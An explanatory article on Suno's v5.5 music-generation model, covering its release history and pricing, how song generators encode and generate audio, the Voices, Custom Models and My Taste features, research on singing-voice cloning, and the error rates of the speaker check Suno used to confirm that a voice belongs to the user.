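# Suno v5.5: Voices, Custom Models and My Taste

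## What Suno v5.5 was and how a song generator works

Suno v5.5 was a music-generation model from the company Suno. A user gave it lyrics and a short description of a style, and it produced a finished recording with singing and instruments. Suno released it on 26 March 2026 and retired it on 9 September 2026, when it launched v6, a generation of models developed with part of the record industry. Until then, v5.5 was the top model on Suno's paid plans. It introduced three features for making songs more personal. Voices generated songs in the user's own singing voice, Custom Models let a user tune a private version of the model on their own tracks, and My Taste kept a record of the genres and moods a user preferred.

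### The company and its plans

Four colleagues from Kensho, a financial technology company, founded Suno in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 2022, according to *Suno*, a company profile for Contrary Research (Tianshi, 2026). They began with software that analyzed audio because their first estimates put good generated music a couple of orders of magnitude out of reach, as chief executive Mikey Shulman recalls in *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview from after the release of v5.5. Then they found a way to compress audio much more efficiently than they had expected, and the estimate no longer applied. Their early system made 12.5-second clips and did not always sing the words it was given.

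The product opened to the public in 2023 as a bot on the chat service Discord and moved to a website later that year. Suno said that by February 2026 more than 100 million people had used it and 2 million were paying for it. In June 2026 Suno announced that it had raised more than $400 million at a valuation of $5.4 billion. Tianshi divides the customers into casual users, people who need music for videos and podcasts, and professional musicians. Casual users are the largest group, while professional musicians are the smallest but bring in the most revenue per person. Shulman told Sequoia Capital that 90% of the people who use Suno on a given day make something, and that most of them do it for the pleasure of making it and never take the song anywhere else.

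Each generation on Suno uses 10 credits and makes two songs. According to Suno's April 2026 pricing page, the free plan came with 50 credits a day, enough for ten songs, and did not allow commercial use. Pro cost $8 a month billed yearly, or $10 billed monthly, and came with 2,500 credits a month, enough for 500 songs. Premier cost $24 a month billed yearly, or $30 billed monthly, and came with 10,000 credits a month and Suno Studio, a browser-based multitrack editor. Subscription credits did not carry over to the next month.

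Only Pro and Premier subscribers could use v5.5. Free users had an older model, v4.5-all, for as long as v5.5 existed. Suno had 2 million subscribers and 100 million people had tried the service, so most people who know Suno have probably never made a song with v5.5.

### The versions from v4 to v6

The dates below come from Suno's model timeline and later announcements, except for v4.5-all, which Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, dates to 21 October 2025.

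| Model | Released | What Suno added or claimed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| v4 | November 2024 | Better vocals; Personas, which saved the style of an existing song for reuse |
| v4.5 | May 2025 | Songs of up to 8 minutes in one generation (4 before); closer adherence to prompts |
| v4.5+ | July 2025 | Adding vocals or an instrumental part to existing audio |
| v5 | September 2025 | Clearer audio, more natural vocals |
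| v4.5-all | October 2025 | A new model for the free plan |
| v5.5 | 26 March 2026 | Voices, Custom Models, My Taste |
| v6, v6-wild, v6-mini | 9 September 2026 | Edits by plain-language request; replaced all earlier models |

Suno's announcement and release note both date v5.5 to 26 March. Some trade coverage, including Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v5.5 AI model with voice capture and personalization features*, gives Friday 27 March, but Suno is the better authority on its own launch.

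The half step in the version number means little. Shulman told Sequoia Capital that research runs continuously, with v6 and v7 already in view, and that where one version ends is "almost an arbitrary cutoff", which the company sets mainly to keep releases regular. In his announcement, *Suno v5.5* (2026), Shulman called the model Suno's best and most expressive yet. In its release note, *Introducing v5.5* (2026), Suno promised "richer arrangements, sharper vocals, and more dynamic sound across every genre". Suno published no benchmark alongside these claims.

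### From lyrics to sound

Suno has never published a technical report on its models, and *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) lists its architecture as undisclosed. Shulman has confirmed some points about Suno's generator in interviews. Other groups have described theirs in detail, and two open systems from early 2026 are good guides to the rest: ACE-Step 1.5 (Gong, Song and colleagues, 2026) and HeartMuLa (*HeartMuLa*, 2026). Suno v5.5 may have differed from both.

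Suppose someone asks for a 1990s hip-hop track about a road trip. The first stage involves only text. Shulman says Suno uses language models to write lyrics from the "road trip" part, and expands "1990s hip-hop" into a longer set of cues that the music model can follow. ACE-Step 1.5's language model also plans the song's tempo, key, duration and structure before any audio exists. Separate encoders then turn the lyrics and style description into lists of numbers, which the audio network uses to generate the song.

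A stereo recording at 48,000 samples per second takes 96,000 numbers per second, so a three-minute song takes more than 17 million. Song generators work on a compressed code because predicting that many numbers one at a time would be far too slow. Engineers train an encoder, which turns audio into this code, together with a decoder, which turns the code back into audio, until the rebuilt sound is close to the original.

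HeartMuLa's code consists of tokens, which are entries from a fixed list. Its encoder produces 12.5 frames per second of audio, and each frame holds eight tokens, each chosen from 8,192 entries. The first token gives a rough version of the sound in that frame, and each later token encodes the error that remains after the ones before it. This makes 100 tokens per second, or 18,000 for a three-minute song, nearly a thousand times fewer numbers than the recording contains.

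ACE-Step 1.5 instead uses continuous values, with 25 frames per second and 64 numbers in each frame. Gong and colleagues report 1,920-fold compression, counting only time steps (48,000 samples become 25 frames). The reduction is 60-fold if we count all the numbers in both stereo channels. This code is longer than HeartMuLa's, but it avoids the loss of detail that comes from rounding sound to the nearest entry in a list.

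Suno probably uses tokens, at least in part. In Amplify Partners' *How to Build AI That Creates Music, with Suno CEO, Mikey Shulman* (2025), Shulman said the team had spent a lot of time on the right way to "tokenize" audio. Suno has not disclosed how many tokens it uses per second or how it builds them.

Then a network has to generate a new code to fit the text. There are two main methods. An autoregressive network writes the code in order, each token in view of everything before it:

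P(song | text) = P(token 1 | text) × P(token 2 | token 1, text) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2, text) × …

At each step, the network assigns a probability to every entry in the list, and the program draws one entry at random according to those probabilities. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can produce two quite different songs.

Diffusion, and its close relative flow matching, work on a whole stretch of audio at once. In training, the program takes the code of a real song and blends it with random noise:

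blend = t × song + (1 − t) × noise

Here t is a random value between 0 and 1. The network receives the blend and learns to predict the direction that leads from the noise to the song. To generate a song, the program starts from pure noise (t = 0) and follows the predicted direction in small steps until t = 1. Gong and colleagues trained a faster version of their network that needs 8 steps instead of 50 and produces a four-minute track in about one second on an Nvidia A100, a data-center chip.

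Suno chose autoregression. Shulman gave Amplify Partners a self-described cartoon of the trade-off, in which autoregression may produce beautiful music that sounds badly recorded, while diffusion produces well-recorded elevator music. Shulman told Sequoia Capital that the choice was about the product. Early competitors made crisp clips of 10 or 12 seconds, and Suno wanted a full song that tells a story, even if it sounded worse. Shulman admits that for a long time people could recognize a Suno song within a second by its poor sound.

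By 2026 a song generator could use both a language model and a diffusion or flow-matching network. Modrzejewski and colleagues find many systems in which the language model first writes a sketch of the whole song and the other network then fills in the acoustic detail. In ACE-Step 1.5, for example, the language model writes five codes per second, and a network of about 2 billion parameters renders them. The rendering network's output can be worse in use than in training because it trains on clean sketches taken from real songs but then receives the language model's own sketches, including any mistakes.

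Suno v5.5 may well have had a second stage of this kind, but that is a guess. Stewart (2026), in *How AI Music Works*, writes that Suno "appears to" combine autoregression with a diffusion stage that raises the fidelity. This would be a sensible remedy for the poor sound that Shulman describes, though he does not mention such a stage in his interviews.

Some open systems, such as YuE, predict the vocals and the accompaniment as two separate streams of tokens. Shulman says Suno's models instead handle everything as one sound, with no built-in categories for voices or instruments. He argues that rules limit what a model can produce, so one restricted to the 12 tones of Western music will never produce a thirteenth.

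Finally, the system turns the code back into a recording. ACE-Step 1.5's decoder does this directly. HeartMuLa's tokens have lost some detail, so a flow-matching network with about 1.5 billion parameters first uses them to generate a richer continuous code, in 10 steps. A decoder then turns that code into audio at 48,000 samples per second.

Many developers then train the network further on listeners' choices. Of the 25 song systems from 2025 and 2026 that Modrzejewski and colleagues list, 11 have a stage that tunes the model toward preferences or other rewards. Suno produces two songs for each request, and the company says it learns from signals about which one the user preferred, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models*. Shulman considers this data, along with research, more important than scale, and describes Suno's models as "pretty small".

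### Where the three features fit in

There are several points in this process at which a user's own material can enter, and four terms help to tell them apart.

Conditioning means steering a model with extra input while its weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay the same. Adding "brushed drums" to a prompt puts them in that song, but the next song won't have them unless its prompt asks for them too. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a small set of examples, which changes its weights or adds new ones. After fine-tuning on a fiddler's recordings, a model may include fiddle even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Users of ACE-Step 1.5, by Gong and colleagues, can fine-tune it by training a small set of added weights on just a few songs.

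A speaker embedding is a list of numbers, computed from a recording, that represents whose voice it is. A lullaby and a rock chorus by the same singer should give similar lists, while the same lullaby by another singer should give a different one. HeartMuLa compared such embeddings to check whether compression preserved the singers' voices. Stem separation splits a finished recording into parts such as vocals and drums, for example to extract the vocals from a songwriter's demo with guitar.

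To train ACE-Step 1.5, Gong and colleagues isolated voices and instruments from recordings and cut them into 30-second samples. A dedicated encoder turns each sample into numbers that guide the audio network. The system can then imitate the sound of a new voice from a sample, without further training.

The table describes the three features of v5.5 in these terms. The third column is partly inference, since Suno has not explained how any of them worked internally.

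| Feature | What the user supplied | What it appears to have changed | Who had access at launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voices | A recording of their own singing, plus a spoken phrase for an ownership check | The input: information about the voice, added to lyrics and style (conditioning) | Pro and Premier |
| Custom Models | At least six of their own tracks, made outside Suno | The model: changed or added weights (fine-tuning) | Pro and Premier, up to three models each |
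| My Taste | Nothing extra; Suno learned from what they made | The text: a longer, more personal style prompt | Everyone |

The entry for Custom Models is the best supported, because Suno's release note describes uploading tracks "to train a personalized version of v5.5". Suno does not say whether that version was a full copy of the model with new weights or the shared model with a small addition. The second option would be much cheaper to store and run for many subscribers.

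It is less clear whether Voices uses conditioning or fine-tuning. Suno's help page *What's New in v5.5* calls it an evolution of Personas, which fits conditioning on a saved input that a user can attach to any new song. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno brings its voice clone tool to iOS and Android* describes Suno as stripping the vocal from a user's track "to train on", which taken literally would mean fine-tuning. But journalists often use "train" loosely, and published systems can copy a voice without any training, so conditioning is more likely. The same article reports that Suno opened a limited version of Voices to free users on 7 August 2026, a month before v5.5 disappeared.

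The evidence is better for My Taste. According to the release note, Suno applied the learned preferences whenever someone used the Magic Wand, a button that expands a short style prompt into a longer one. Free users also had My Taste while generating with v4.5-all, so the feature cannot have depended on anything specific to the weights of v5.5.

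## Setting up a singing voice and making songs with it

Voices needed as little as 15 seconds of singing, compared with six finished tracks for a Custom Model. The user supplied a recording, passed a check and saved the result as a voice profile, which could be used for any number of new songs. A fault in the recording could affect every song made with the profile, so the recording was worth preparing carefully.

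### Making a voice profile

According to Suno's help page *Voices*, users clicked Add Voice on the Create page and saw a list of any existing profiles. They could make a new one from a live recording, an uploaded file or a song in their Suno library.

Recording live was the quickest option, and the user could immediately redo a bad take. But Music Business Worldwide reports that setup worked only on desktop computers until August 2026, so the user usually had to sing wherever the computer was. With an upload, the user could record several takes somewhere quieter, with a better microphone, and submit the best one. The library option suited people who had already uploaded their singing to Suno and built a song around it. It was riskier if Suno had regenerated the vocals while making the song, because the profile would then copy an imitation of the user's voice.

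The recording could last from 15 seconds to 4 minutes, and the user then selected the best 2 minutes, so they could leave out false starts and weak verses. Phipps (2026) recommends recording at least a minute in *Your Voice, Reimagined*, Suno's tips page of 5 June, saying that a longer sample gives better and more consistent results. Suno has published no measurements of how much the extra length helps.

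RouteNote's *Suno brings Voices to its mobile app for iOS and Android* gives one minute as the minimum recording length for the later mobile version. This may be Phipps's advice restated as a requirement, since Suno's help page gives a minimum of 15 seconds and no separate figure for phones.

Suno accepted either unaccompanied singing or a full mix, using stem separation to extract the vocal from the mix. It recommended unaccompanied singing. Separation can leave traces of guitar or cymbals in the vocal, and it can remove some of the voice along with the instruments. Backing vocals are even harder to separate from the lead because they are also voices. In *SoulX-Singer*, Qian, Meng and colleagues (2026) prepared commercial songs for training a singing model by using one network to isolate the lead vocal from the instruments and harmonies, and a second to remove the echo that studios add in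 mixing. Someone who has a demo with guitar and can still sing the song is therefore better off recording it again without the guitar. A full mix makes sense mainly for a performance that the singer can't repeat.

Suno later released a better stem separation tool, which its *What's New* release notes describe as "free from artifacts". The notes don't mention whether Voices used it.

The room matters because a model may treat its echo as part of the voice. Phipps suggests recording in a car, a quiet place outdoors or a room with a fluffy rug, and warns against bathrooms, hallways and noise from televisions, traffic and fridges. Suno also recommends a good microphone but names no type or price. In *Recording Vocals*, a guide for the magazine Sound on Sound, Houghton (2022) lists the usual faults of home recordings, including boomy or boxy sound, hiss, distortion and popping plosives (bursts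 of air from letters such as "p"). Users could listen for these faults when Suno played the audio back, before they accepted it.

Phipps advises singing the lyrics once for practice and then recording a confident take, which doesn't have to be flawless. Suno's dialog also accepted speech. *Everyone-Can-Sing*, described below, found speech samples workable in a published system, but a spoken sample doesn't show how the user sounds on a long high note.

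A sung sample may not suit every song. Phipps notes that a voice that sounds intimate in a folk song can feel flat in high-energy pop. This may be because a recording combines the singer's identity with their style of singing, and the two are hard to separate. *An Extensive Analysis of the Singing Voice Conversion Challenge 2025 Evaluation Results* (2025) describes a research contest in which entrants had to change the style of a performance while preserving the singer's identity. In one of the two tasks, their training data contained no recordings of that singer. Since Suno let users keep several profiles, a singer could make one from a quiet ballad and another from a loud chorus, then choose whichever suited the song. Suno does not suggest this, but it would be easy to try.

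After accepting the preview, the user read a short phrase aloud so that Suno could check whose voice it was. The user could then add a name, an image and a skill level, such as beginner or advanced. Suno doesn't say whether the skill level affected the singing. Finally, the user ticked a box to confirm their right to use the voice, then saved the profile.

### Generating with the profile

Suno loaded the new profile into the Create form straight away. The user then added lyrics, a style prompt and a title, much as for any other song. They also had to check that v5.5 was selected, because no other model at the time supported the new Voices.

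The Audio Influence slider was the setting specific to making songs with a voice. Suno's *How to Use*, a help page about its sliders, lists two that were always present in Custom mode. Weirdness ran from safe to chaotic, with 50% as normal, and Style Influence set how closely the song followed the style prompt. A third, Audio Influence, appeared when the user supplied audio. For Voices, Suno recommends setting it "fairly high" but gives no number.

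Suno has not explained how the slider works. Many generators control the strength of an input with a technique known as classifier-free guidance, in which the program runs the network twice at each step, once with the input and once without it. Applied to a voice, it would look like this:

result = prediction without voice + s × (prediction with voice − prediction without voice)

At s = 0 the voice has no effect, and at s = 1 the result is the network's ordinary prediction with the voice included. Above 1, the program exaggerates the difference the voice makes. This can make the result sound more like the voice, but it can also push the sound outside the range of the network's training data.

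If Audio Influence worked in a similar way, the highest setting would not always be the best. Consistent with this, Whittaker, who sells training for Suno users, reports in *How to Change Voices in Suno (and Use Your Own)* that too much Audio Influence can cause artifacts and rigid singing. Whittaker also warns that a style prompt with many adjectives about the vocals can make the singer sound less like the user's natural voice. It seems sensible to start with a style prompt that describes only the genre, mood and instruments.

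The slider outlived v5.5. Blake Crosley's *Suno Guide*, in its edition for v6, still lists it beside Weirdness and Style Influence.

### How a model can sing in a voice it has barely heard

A minute or two of audio can be enough to clone a singing voice because the network has already learned how to sing, and how voices vary, by training on thousands of hours of singing by many people. The sample only has to show which voice to produce. Researchers call this zero-shot cloning if the network does no further training on the new voice.

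*P-MUSE* (2026), a paper on generating instrumental music, reviews speech synthesis and distinguishes two ways for a network to imitate a voice from a recording. In one, a separate encoder reduces the recording to a speaker embedding. In the other, the network receives the recording itself as an example to follow. The second method preserves more detail about sound and pronunciation, but the network generally also needs a transcript of the recording.

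To measure likeness, researchers compute an embedding of the original recording and another of the generated singing. They then take the cosine similarity of the two lists, a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the formula multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products, and the bottom multiplies the lengths of the lists. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, though real embeddings typically contain hundreds of numbers. A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated.

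The closest published match to what Suno offered is probably UniSinger, which generates a whole song, with accompaniment, around a speaker embedding. In *Towards Unified Song Generation and Singing Voice Conversion with Accompaniment Co-Generation*, Zhang, Qiang and colleagues (2026) attached the embedding to the network's other inputs at every time step, so the network always had information about the voice.

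They also trained the network in stages. It first learned to make songs from lyrics and a style description, with no specific singer. It then learned to rebuild singing from two inputs: a code for the words with the speaker's identity removed, and the speaker embedding. Because the embedding was the only source of information about the voice, the network had to learn to use it. Zhang and colleagues added the embedding to song generation after this stage.

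UniSinger scored 68.85% for likeness. The score fell to 53.24% without the rebuilding stage, and to 50.24% when the embedding entered the network by a different route instead of being attached at every step, although that change made the words slightly clearer.

Among rival systems, YuE scored 65.15% and DiffRhythm+ 64.21%. SongLM scored 55.43% even though it was not good at copying a given singer. The useful part of this scale therefore seems to begin above 50%, and 68.85% does not mean "69% of the way to a perfect copy". The automatic scores also differed from human ratings. In a test with 30 listeners, YuE had the highest median rating for similarity, ahead of UniSinger, so a lead of a few points on the automatic score is weak evidence of which voice a singer's friends would recognize.

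Qian and colleagues took the other approach and gave their network an excerpt of real singing. In the first stage of training, the excerpt and the passage the network had to generate came from separate parts of the same recording, so it couldn't simply continue the excerpt and had to rely more on the lyrics and notes. In the second stage, it trained on passages of 30 to 90 seconds, each with the preceding passage as the excerpt.

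The SoulX-Singer paper tested its model on 50 singers who were not in the training data of that model or the models it was compared with. When SoulX-Singer sang from written notes, its similarity to the excerpt of the singer's voice was 0.922 in Mandarin and 0.914 in English. The scores fell to 0.902 and 0.870 when it followed a pitch curve taken from another recording, perhaps because the curve includes some of the other singer's habits.

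These figures look far better than UniSinger's, but the two papers used different singers and tested different tasks. SoulX-Singer received a melody and produced only the vocal, while UniSinger also had to generate the melody and accompaniment. Suno's task was closer to UniSinger's.

An excerpt can also carry unwanted features into the song. When Qian and colleagues used a sample in one language to produce singing in the other, a rival system called Vevosing had a word error rate of 72%, which they attribute to speech patterns leaking from the sample. SoulX-Singer's error rate was 11%, with a similarity of 0.898, so the problem is avoidable. *CoMelSinger* (2025), another system that uses short excerpts, reports only a small loss of quality on singers from outside its training data.

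The alternative is to fine-tune the model for each voice, which can give a closer likeness. *Everyone-Can-Sing* (2025) compared zero-shot systems, using samples of 5 to 7 seconds, with ExpressiveSinger, a model whose training data included the singer. Listeners rated ExpressiveSinger's similarity to the singer above that of every zero-shot system, and almost as high as the similarity between two real recordings of one person. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the models differed in other ways too. In the same experiment, spoken and sung samples led to singing of about the same quality for most of the systems.

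Fine-tuning also has trouble with very short recordings. *LoRP-TTS* (2025), a paper on personalized speech, notes that earlier methods of adapting a model from a few examples did much worse with only a few seconds of audio, and that researchers had mostly tested them on clean, studio-like recordings. LoRP-TTS trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, but a company using it for every user would still have to train and store separate weights for each voice.

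Another possible method is voice conversion, in which the system first generates a song with any singer, then replaces that singer's voice with the user's while keeping the words and melody. UniSinger can also do this, with a similarity score of 0.712, slightly above its score for new songs. However, conversion normally works on a vocal by itself, so the result may not fit the accompaniment. Zhang and colleagues had listeners rate how well the two fitted together. UniSinger scored 3.89 when it generated the accompaniment along with the converted voice, while the best system that used a separate program for the accompaniment scored 3.52.

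Suno has not disclosed which method it used, but three details favor conditioning over fine-tuning. A new profile was ready as soon as the user saved it. Sonilo, a company blog, reports that Suno took about 10 seconds to process a 60-second clip, which leaves little time for training. Users could also adjust the voice's influence from song to song, which is easy to do with an extra input. None of these is decisive, since Suno could have trained something small very quickly, and added weights can also be turned up or down. Conversion seems less likely, because Shulman describes Suno's models as treating a song as one sound with no separate vocal.

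It is harder to tell whether Suno used an embedding, an excerpt or both. Suno never asked users for the words of their sample, but it could have transcribed them automatically. The 2-minute limit would make sense for an excerpt, because a longer excerpt takes up more of the network's input, while an embedding stays the same size however long the recording is. At HeartMuLa's rate of 100 tokens per second, a 2-minute excerpt comes to 12,000 tokens. But Suno might have set the limit for many other reasons.

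### Voices and Personas

Voices is easy to confuse with Personas, a related feature that came before it. According to Suno's *What are Personas?*, a Persona saved the vocals and style of a finished song, and filled in the style prompt automatically whenever the user chose it for a new song. A voice profile was made from a recording of a real person, and the user still had to choose the style.

If Suno invented a smoky alto for a user's jazz song, a Persona made from that song would give later songs a similar alto and a similar jazz sound. A voice profile would instead put the user's own voice into a song of any genre. Personas were public by default, and other people could use the public ones. Voice profiles were private and subject to the spoken check.

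Personas could not guarantee the same singer every time. Jack Righteous, Whittaker's website, reports that Suno updated them in December 2025 to make vocals more consistent between songs, and that Personas did not involve custom voice training.

In v5.5, the Voices button replaced Personas in the Create menu. Personas remained in the Voices menu as Style Personas, according to Suno's *Voices FAQ*. Users could also start a voice profile from the menu of a song in their library, much as they had with Personas.

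### When the voice came out wrong

Suno's FAQ covers the common failures briefly. The table adds two problems from Whittaker's guide, a silent microphone and stiff singing.

| What went wrong | Likely cause | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The singer was a stranger | A model other than v5.5 was selected, or no profile was loaded | Select v5.5 and the profile |
| The singer resembled the user only slightly | Audio Influence was too low, or the sample was poor | Raise the slider, then try a cleaner sample |
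| Echo, noise or leftover backing music | The sample contained it | Make a new profile from clean, unaccompanied singing |
| Stiff singing or strange artifacts | Audio Influence was too high | Lower the slider |
| The spoken check failed | Unclear speech or a noisy room | Read the phrase again, clearly and somewhere quiet |
| The microphone recorded nothing | The browser or computer was blocking it, or the wrong input was selected | Allow access, select the right input and refresh the page, or upload a file |
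| No option to add a voice | The user was under 18 or in an unsupported location | None |

It made sense to check the model and the profile first because that was free, while trying another slider position used up a generation. A new recording took the most effort, but no slider setting could be expected to remove a guitar already in the sample. Whittaker advises changing one thing at a time so the user can tell which change helped.

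Voices generated a new performance that resembled the singer, with its own timing, breaths and phrasing. It did not clean up a recording or place it in a song, and sometimes the only problem was that the user had expected it to. Anyone who wanted their actual performance in the song still had to record it and mix it in.

### From a 60-second recording to two songs

Imagine that in June 2026 Lena, a Pro subscriber, wants to hear herself sing a country ballad. She sits in her parked car and uses her phone to record 60 seconds of herself singing a verse and a chorus without accompaniment. She transfers the file to her computer, clicks Add Voice and uploads it. The clip is shorter than 2 minutes, so she can keep all of it. In the preview she hears a thud where she knocked the phone, so she records the song again and uploads the new take.

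She accepts the second preview, reads the phrase aloud, names the profile "Lena, quiet" and saves it. She pastes in her lyrics, enters "country ballad, acoustic" as the style prompt and adds a title. She checks that v5.5 is selected, sets Audio Influence to 75% (her interpretation of "fairly high") and clicks Create. Suno generates two songs in an imitation of her voice.

This costs her 10 credits, which leaves 2,490 of her monthly 2,500. Suno's instructions for Voices mention no charge for making a profile and no surcharge for using one. Suno priced Personas similarly. According to its release notes, subscribers got 200 free songs at launch and then paid 10 credits, the ordinary price of a generation. Music Business Worldwide reports that paid plans had unlimited access to Voices, but presumably each generation still used credits.

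Lena's 10 credits are worth 4 cents at $10 a month. If neither song sounds enough like her, she can keep the lyrics and style, raise the slider to 85% and generate again. Five rounds would give her ten songs to compare for 50 credits, or 20 cents.

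## How Suno checks that a voice belongs to the user

A voice profile needed only 15 seconds of singing, and recordings that long are easy to find for almost any professional singer. Suno therefore compared the singing with a phrase the user read aloud during setup. Any such comparison will reject some genuine users and accept some impostors. Both errors become more common when one recording is speech and the other is singing.

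### What the user had to show

According to Suno's help page, the software checked whether the user had said the phrase on the screen and whether the speaker was the person singing in the sample. Shulman said in the launch announcement that the phrase was random.

The word test guards against old recordings. Interviews with a famous singer could match the uploaded singing, but even hundreds of them are unlikely to contain a phrase that Suno has just picked at random. The speaker test guards against someone who uploads another person's singing and then reads the phrase in their own voice.

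Suno says the check protects collaborators, creative partners and public figures. For example, it is supposed to stop a producer from making a profile out of a singer's saved vocal takes, because the singer would have to read the phrase. But Suno describes comparing the singing only with the spoken phrase, not with any record of the account holder's voice. A pass is therefore evidence that the singer took part, but it doesn't show that the singer owns the account.

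Analyzing a voice also can't show whether the singer has the right to take part. A singer with a recording contract, for example, may have promised a label not to sing for anyone else. For such cases, Suno relied on the rights confirmation that the user ticked during setup.

Voices was only for people aged 18 and over, and it was unavailable in some locations. Suno doesn't list those locations or give a reason in its FAQ, though laws on biometric data are a plausible one. Suno says it hopes to expand access.

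Some coverage overstated the strength of the check. The Decoder's *Suno 5.5 lets users sing their own AI-generated songs* says that it "makes sure only the user's own voice gets used". Suno says only that the step "protects against" unauthorized use. Suno's wording is more accurate, because comparing voices produces a score, which can't prove that a voice belongs to the user.

### How software compares two voices

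Suno has not said how its speaker test works. The usual method is speaker verification, in which an encoder network turns each of the two recordings into a speaker embedding. The recordings are judged to be the same speaker if the cosine similarity of their embeddings reaches a chosen threshold. Researchers also use this similarity to score cloned voices.

The encoder is trained on recordings of many people. Training pushes embeddings of the same person together and embeddings of different people apart, until an embedding depends mostly on who is speaking. In *ReDimNet2+*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) used about 8,675 hours of speech by 63,934 people. They altered about half of the training examples with noise, echo, filtering or compression so that the encoder would learn to ignore such differences.

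A similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing which encoder produced it. *From Voiceprints to User Entities* (2026), a paper about voice assistants with several users, tested two encoders on the same recordings and set each threshold to accept 2% of impostors. The thresholds were 0.475 and 0.613, so a score of 0.55 would pass with the first encoder but fail with the second.

A person produces speech anew each time, and it varies with their mood, health, age and style of speaking, as well as with the microphone. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is therefore a mistake to think of an embedding as a fingerprint. The paper traces the popular idea of the "voiceprint" to Lawrence Kersta, who in 1962 reported identifying speakers correctly 99.65% of the time from pictures of their speech. His experiments used isolated words, recordings from the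 same period and a closed list of candidates, and forensic specialists have since rejected the method. Modern encoders are far better, but their error rates, like Kersta's, apply only to the kind of recordings used in the test.

There are two such rates, and *Koopman Regularized Deep Speech Disentanglement for Speaker Verification* (2026) gives the standard definitions:

false acceptance rate = impostor attempts accepted / all impostor attempts

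false rejection rate = genuine attempts refused / all genuine attempts

Raising the threshold lowers the false acceptance rate and raises the false rejection rate. At some threshold the two rates are equal, and researchers use this shared value, called the equal error rate (EER), to compare systems. An EER of 0% is perfect, and 50% is no better than tossing a coin. Companies often have good reason to choose a threshold where the two rates differ.

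### What the error rates mean for users

Suppose people make 100,000 attempts to pass the check, impostors make 1% of them, and both error rates are 2%. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements of Suno. The check would refuse 1,980 of the 99,000 genuine attempts and accept 20 of the 1,000 impostor attempts.

The check refuses 2,960 attempts, of which 980 are by impostors, so two thirds of the refusals are mistakes. This happens because genuine users far outnumber impostors. Suno would therefore be wrong to treat a refusal as good evidence that someone was trying to steal a voice.

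The next table shows what moving the threshold could do. The rates in the lenient and strict rows are also invented.

| Threshold | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Impostors accepted, of 1,000 | Genuine users refused, of 99,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lenient | 8% | 0.5% | 80 | 495 |
| Equal error rate | 2% | 2% | 20 | 1,980 |
| Strict | 0.5% | 6% | 5 | 5,940 |

The strict threshold keeps out 15 more impostors than the one in the middle row, but it also turns away 3,960 more genuine users. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm each mistake does. A genuine user who is turned away usually loses a minute and tries again, while an impostor who gets through can make any number of songs in someone else's voice. I expect most singers would prefer the strict threshold and most subscribers the lenient one.

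Suno told users who failed the check to read the phrase again in a quiet place. At a 2% rejection rate, only about 40 of the 99,000 genuine users would fail twice if attempts were independent. In practice, the same people will tend to fail repeatedly because their sample is poor or the encoder handles their voice badly. Retries also give impostors more chances, so single-attempt error rates do not fully describe a service that allows several attempts.

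The word test also rejects some genuine users, for instance when they mumble or the software gets their words wrong. If it also wrongly failed 2% of genuine users, independently of the speaker test, the two tests together would reject nearly 4%.

### Why speech is hard to match with singing

Encoders are very good at comparing two clips of ordinary speech. Borodin and colleagues reached an EER of 0.35% with four-second clips from VoxCeleb1, a standard test set made up mostly of YouTube interviews. At that rate, the check in the example would refuse about 350 genuine users and accept three or four impostors.

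The most direct measurements of Suno's harder task are from 2020. *CN-Celeb* (2020) describes recordings of 3,000 Chinese celebrities in 11 genres, including singing and public speeches. Its test used an encoder trained mainly on interviews and covered every combination of genres for the enrollment recording (the sample on file) and the recording later compared with it.

| Enrollment | Later recording | EER |
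| --- | --- | --- |
| Speech | Speech | 3.21% |
| Speech | Singing | 24.95% |
| Singing | Speech | 21.86% |
| Singing | Singing | 20.86% |

Suno's check corresponds to the third row. With an EER of 21.86%, it would reject about 21,600 of the 99,000 genuine users and accept 219 of the 1,000 impostors. A company could hardly sell a feature that rejected a fifth of its genuine users, so Suno presumably had a better encoder, a more lenient threshold or both.

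In the last row, both recordings are singing and the EER is still above 20%, so mismatch is only part of the problem. Singing is hard for an encoder that has learned mostly from speech, and the backgrounds and recording conditions in the singing videos also varied more.

Later work found the same weakness in other encoders. In *Singer Identity Representation Learning using Self-Supervised Techniques* (2024), an encoder trained on speech had an equal error rate (EER) of 0.28% on one speech collection and 12.31% on a singing collection.

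Despite recent progress on speech, speaker-verification systems still make more errors when the recordings being compared differ in genre. *OpenSVBench* (Shangguan, Xu and Wang, 2026) tested 18 public systems on 440,000 pairs of recordings chosen to test changes of genre. The average equal error rate (EER) was 27.36%, and even the five best systems overall had EERs of about 26% to 27%. For comparison, the paper cites a recent system with an EER of 0.14% on VoxCeleb1. The genre test uses CN-Celeb recordings but does not report singing separately, so error rates on Suno's task may be higher or lower.

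This is difficult partly because singing covers a wider range of sounds than speech. A singer may hold a vowel for several seconds, add vibrato, or sing more than an octave above their speaking pitch. *JukeBox* (Chowdhury, Cozzo and Ross, 2020) points out that everyday speech gives an encoder only a limited sample of what a voice can do.

*Tutti* (2026), a paper on generating songs with several singers, reports similarity scores for singing from an encoder trained on speech. Pairs of clips by the same singer averaged 0.54, while pairs by different singers averaged 0.28. Two clips of the same person speaking often score above 0.7. The paper took each same-singer pair from a single verse, assuming that one person usually sings a whole verse, so a few pairs may be mislabeled.

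The paper also reports the spread of the scores, which allows a rough estimate of the error rates. If both sets of scores followed bell curves, a threshold of 0.4 would wrongly refuse about 25% of same-singer pairs and wrongly accept about 22% of different-singer pairs. A threshold of 0.6 would cut wrong acceptances to about 2% but raise wrong refusals to about 63%. With this encoder, no threshold would make the check both secure and pleasant to use.

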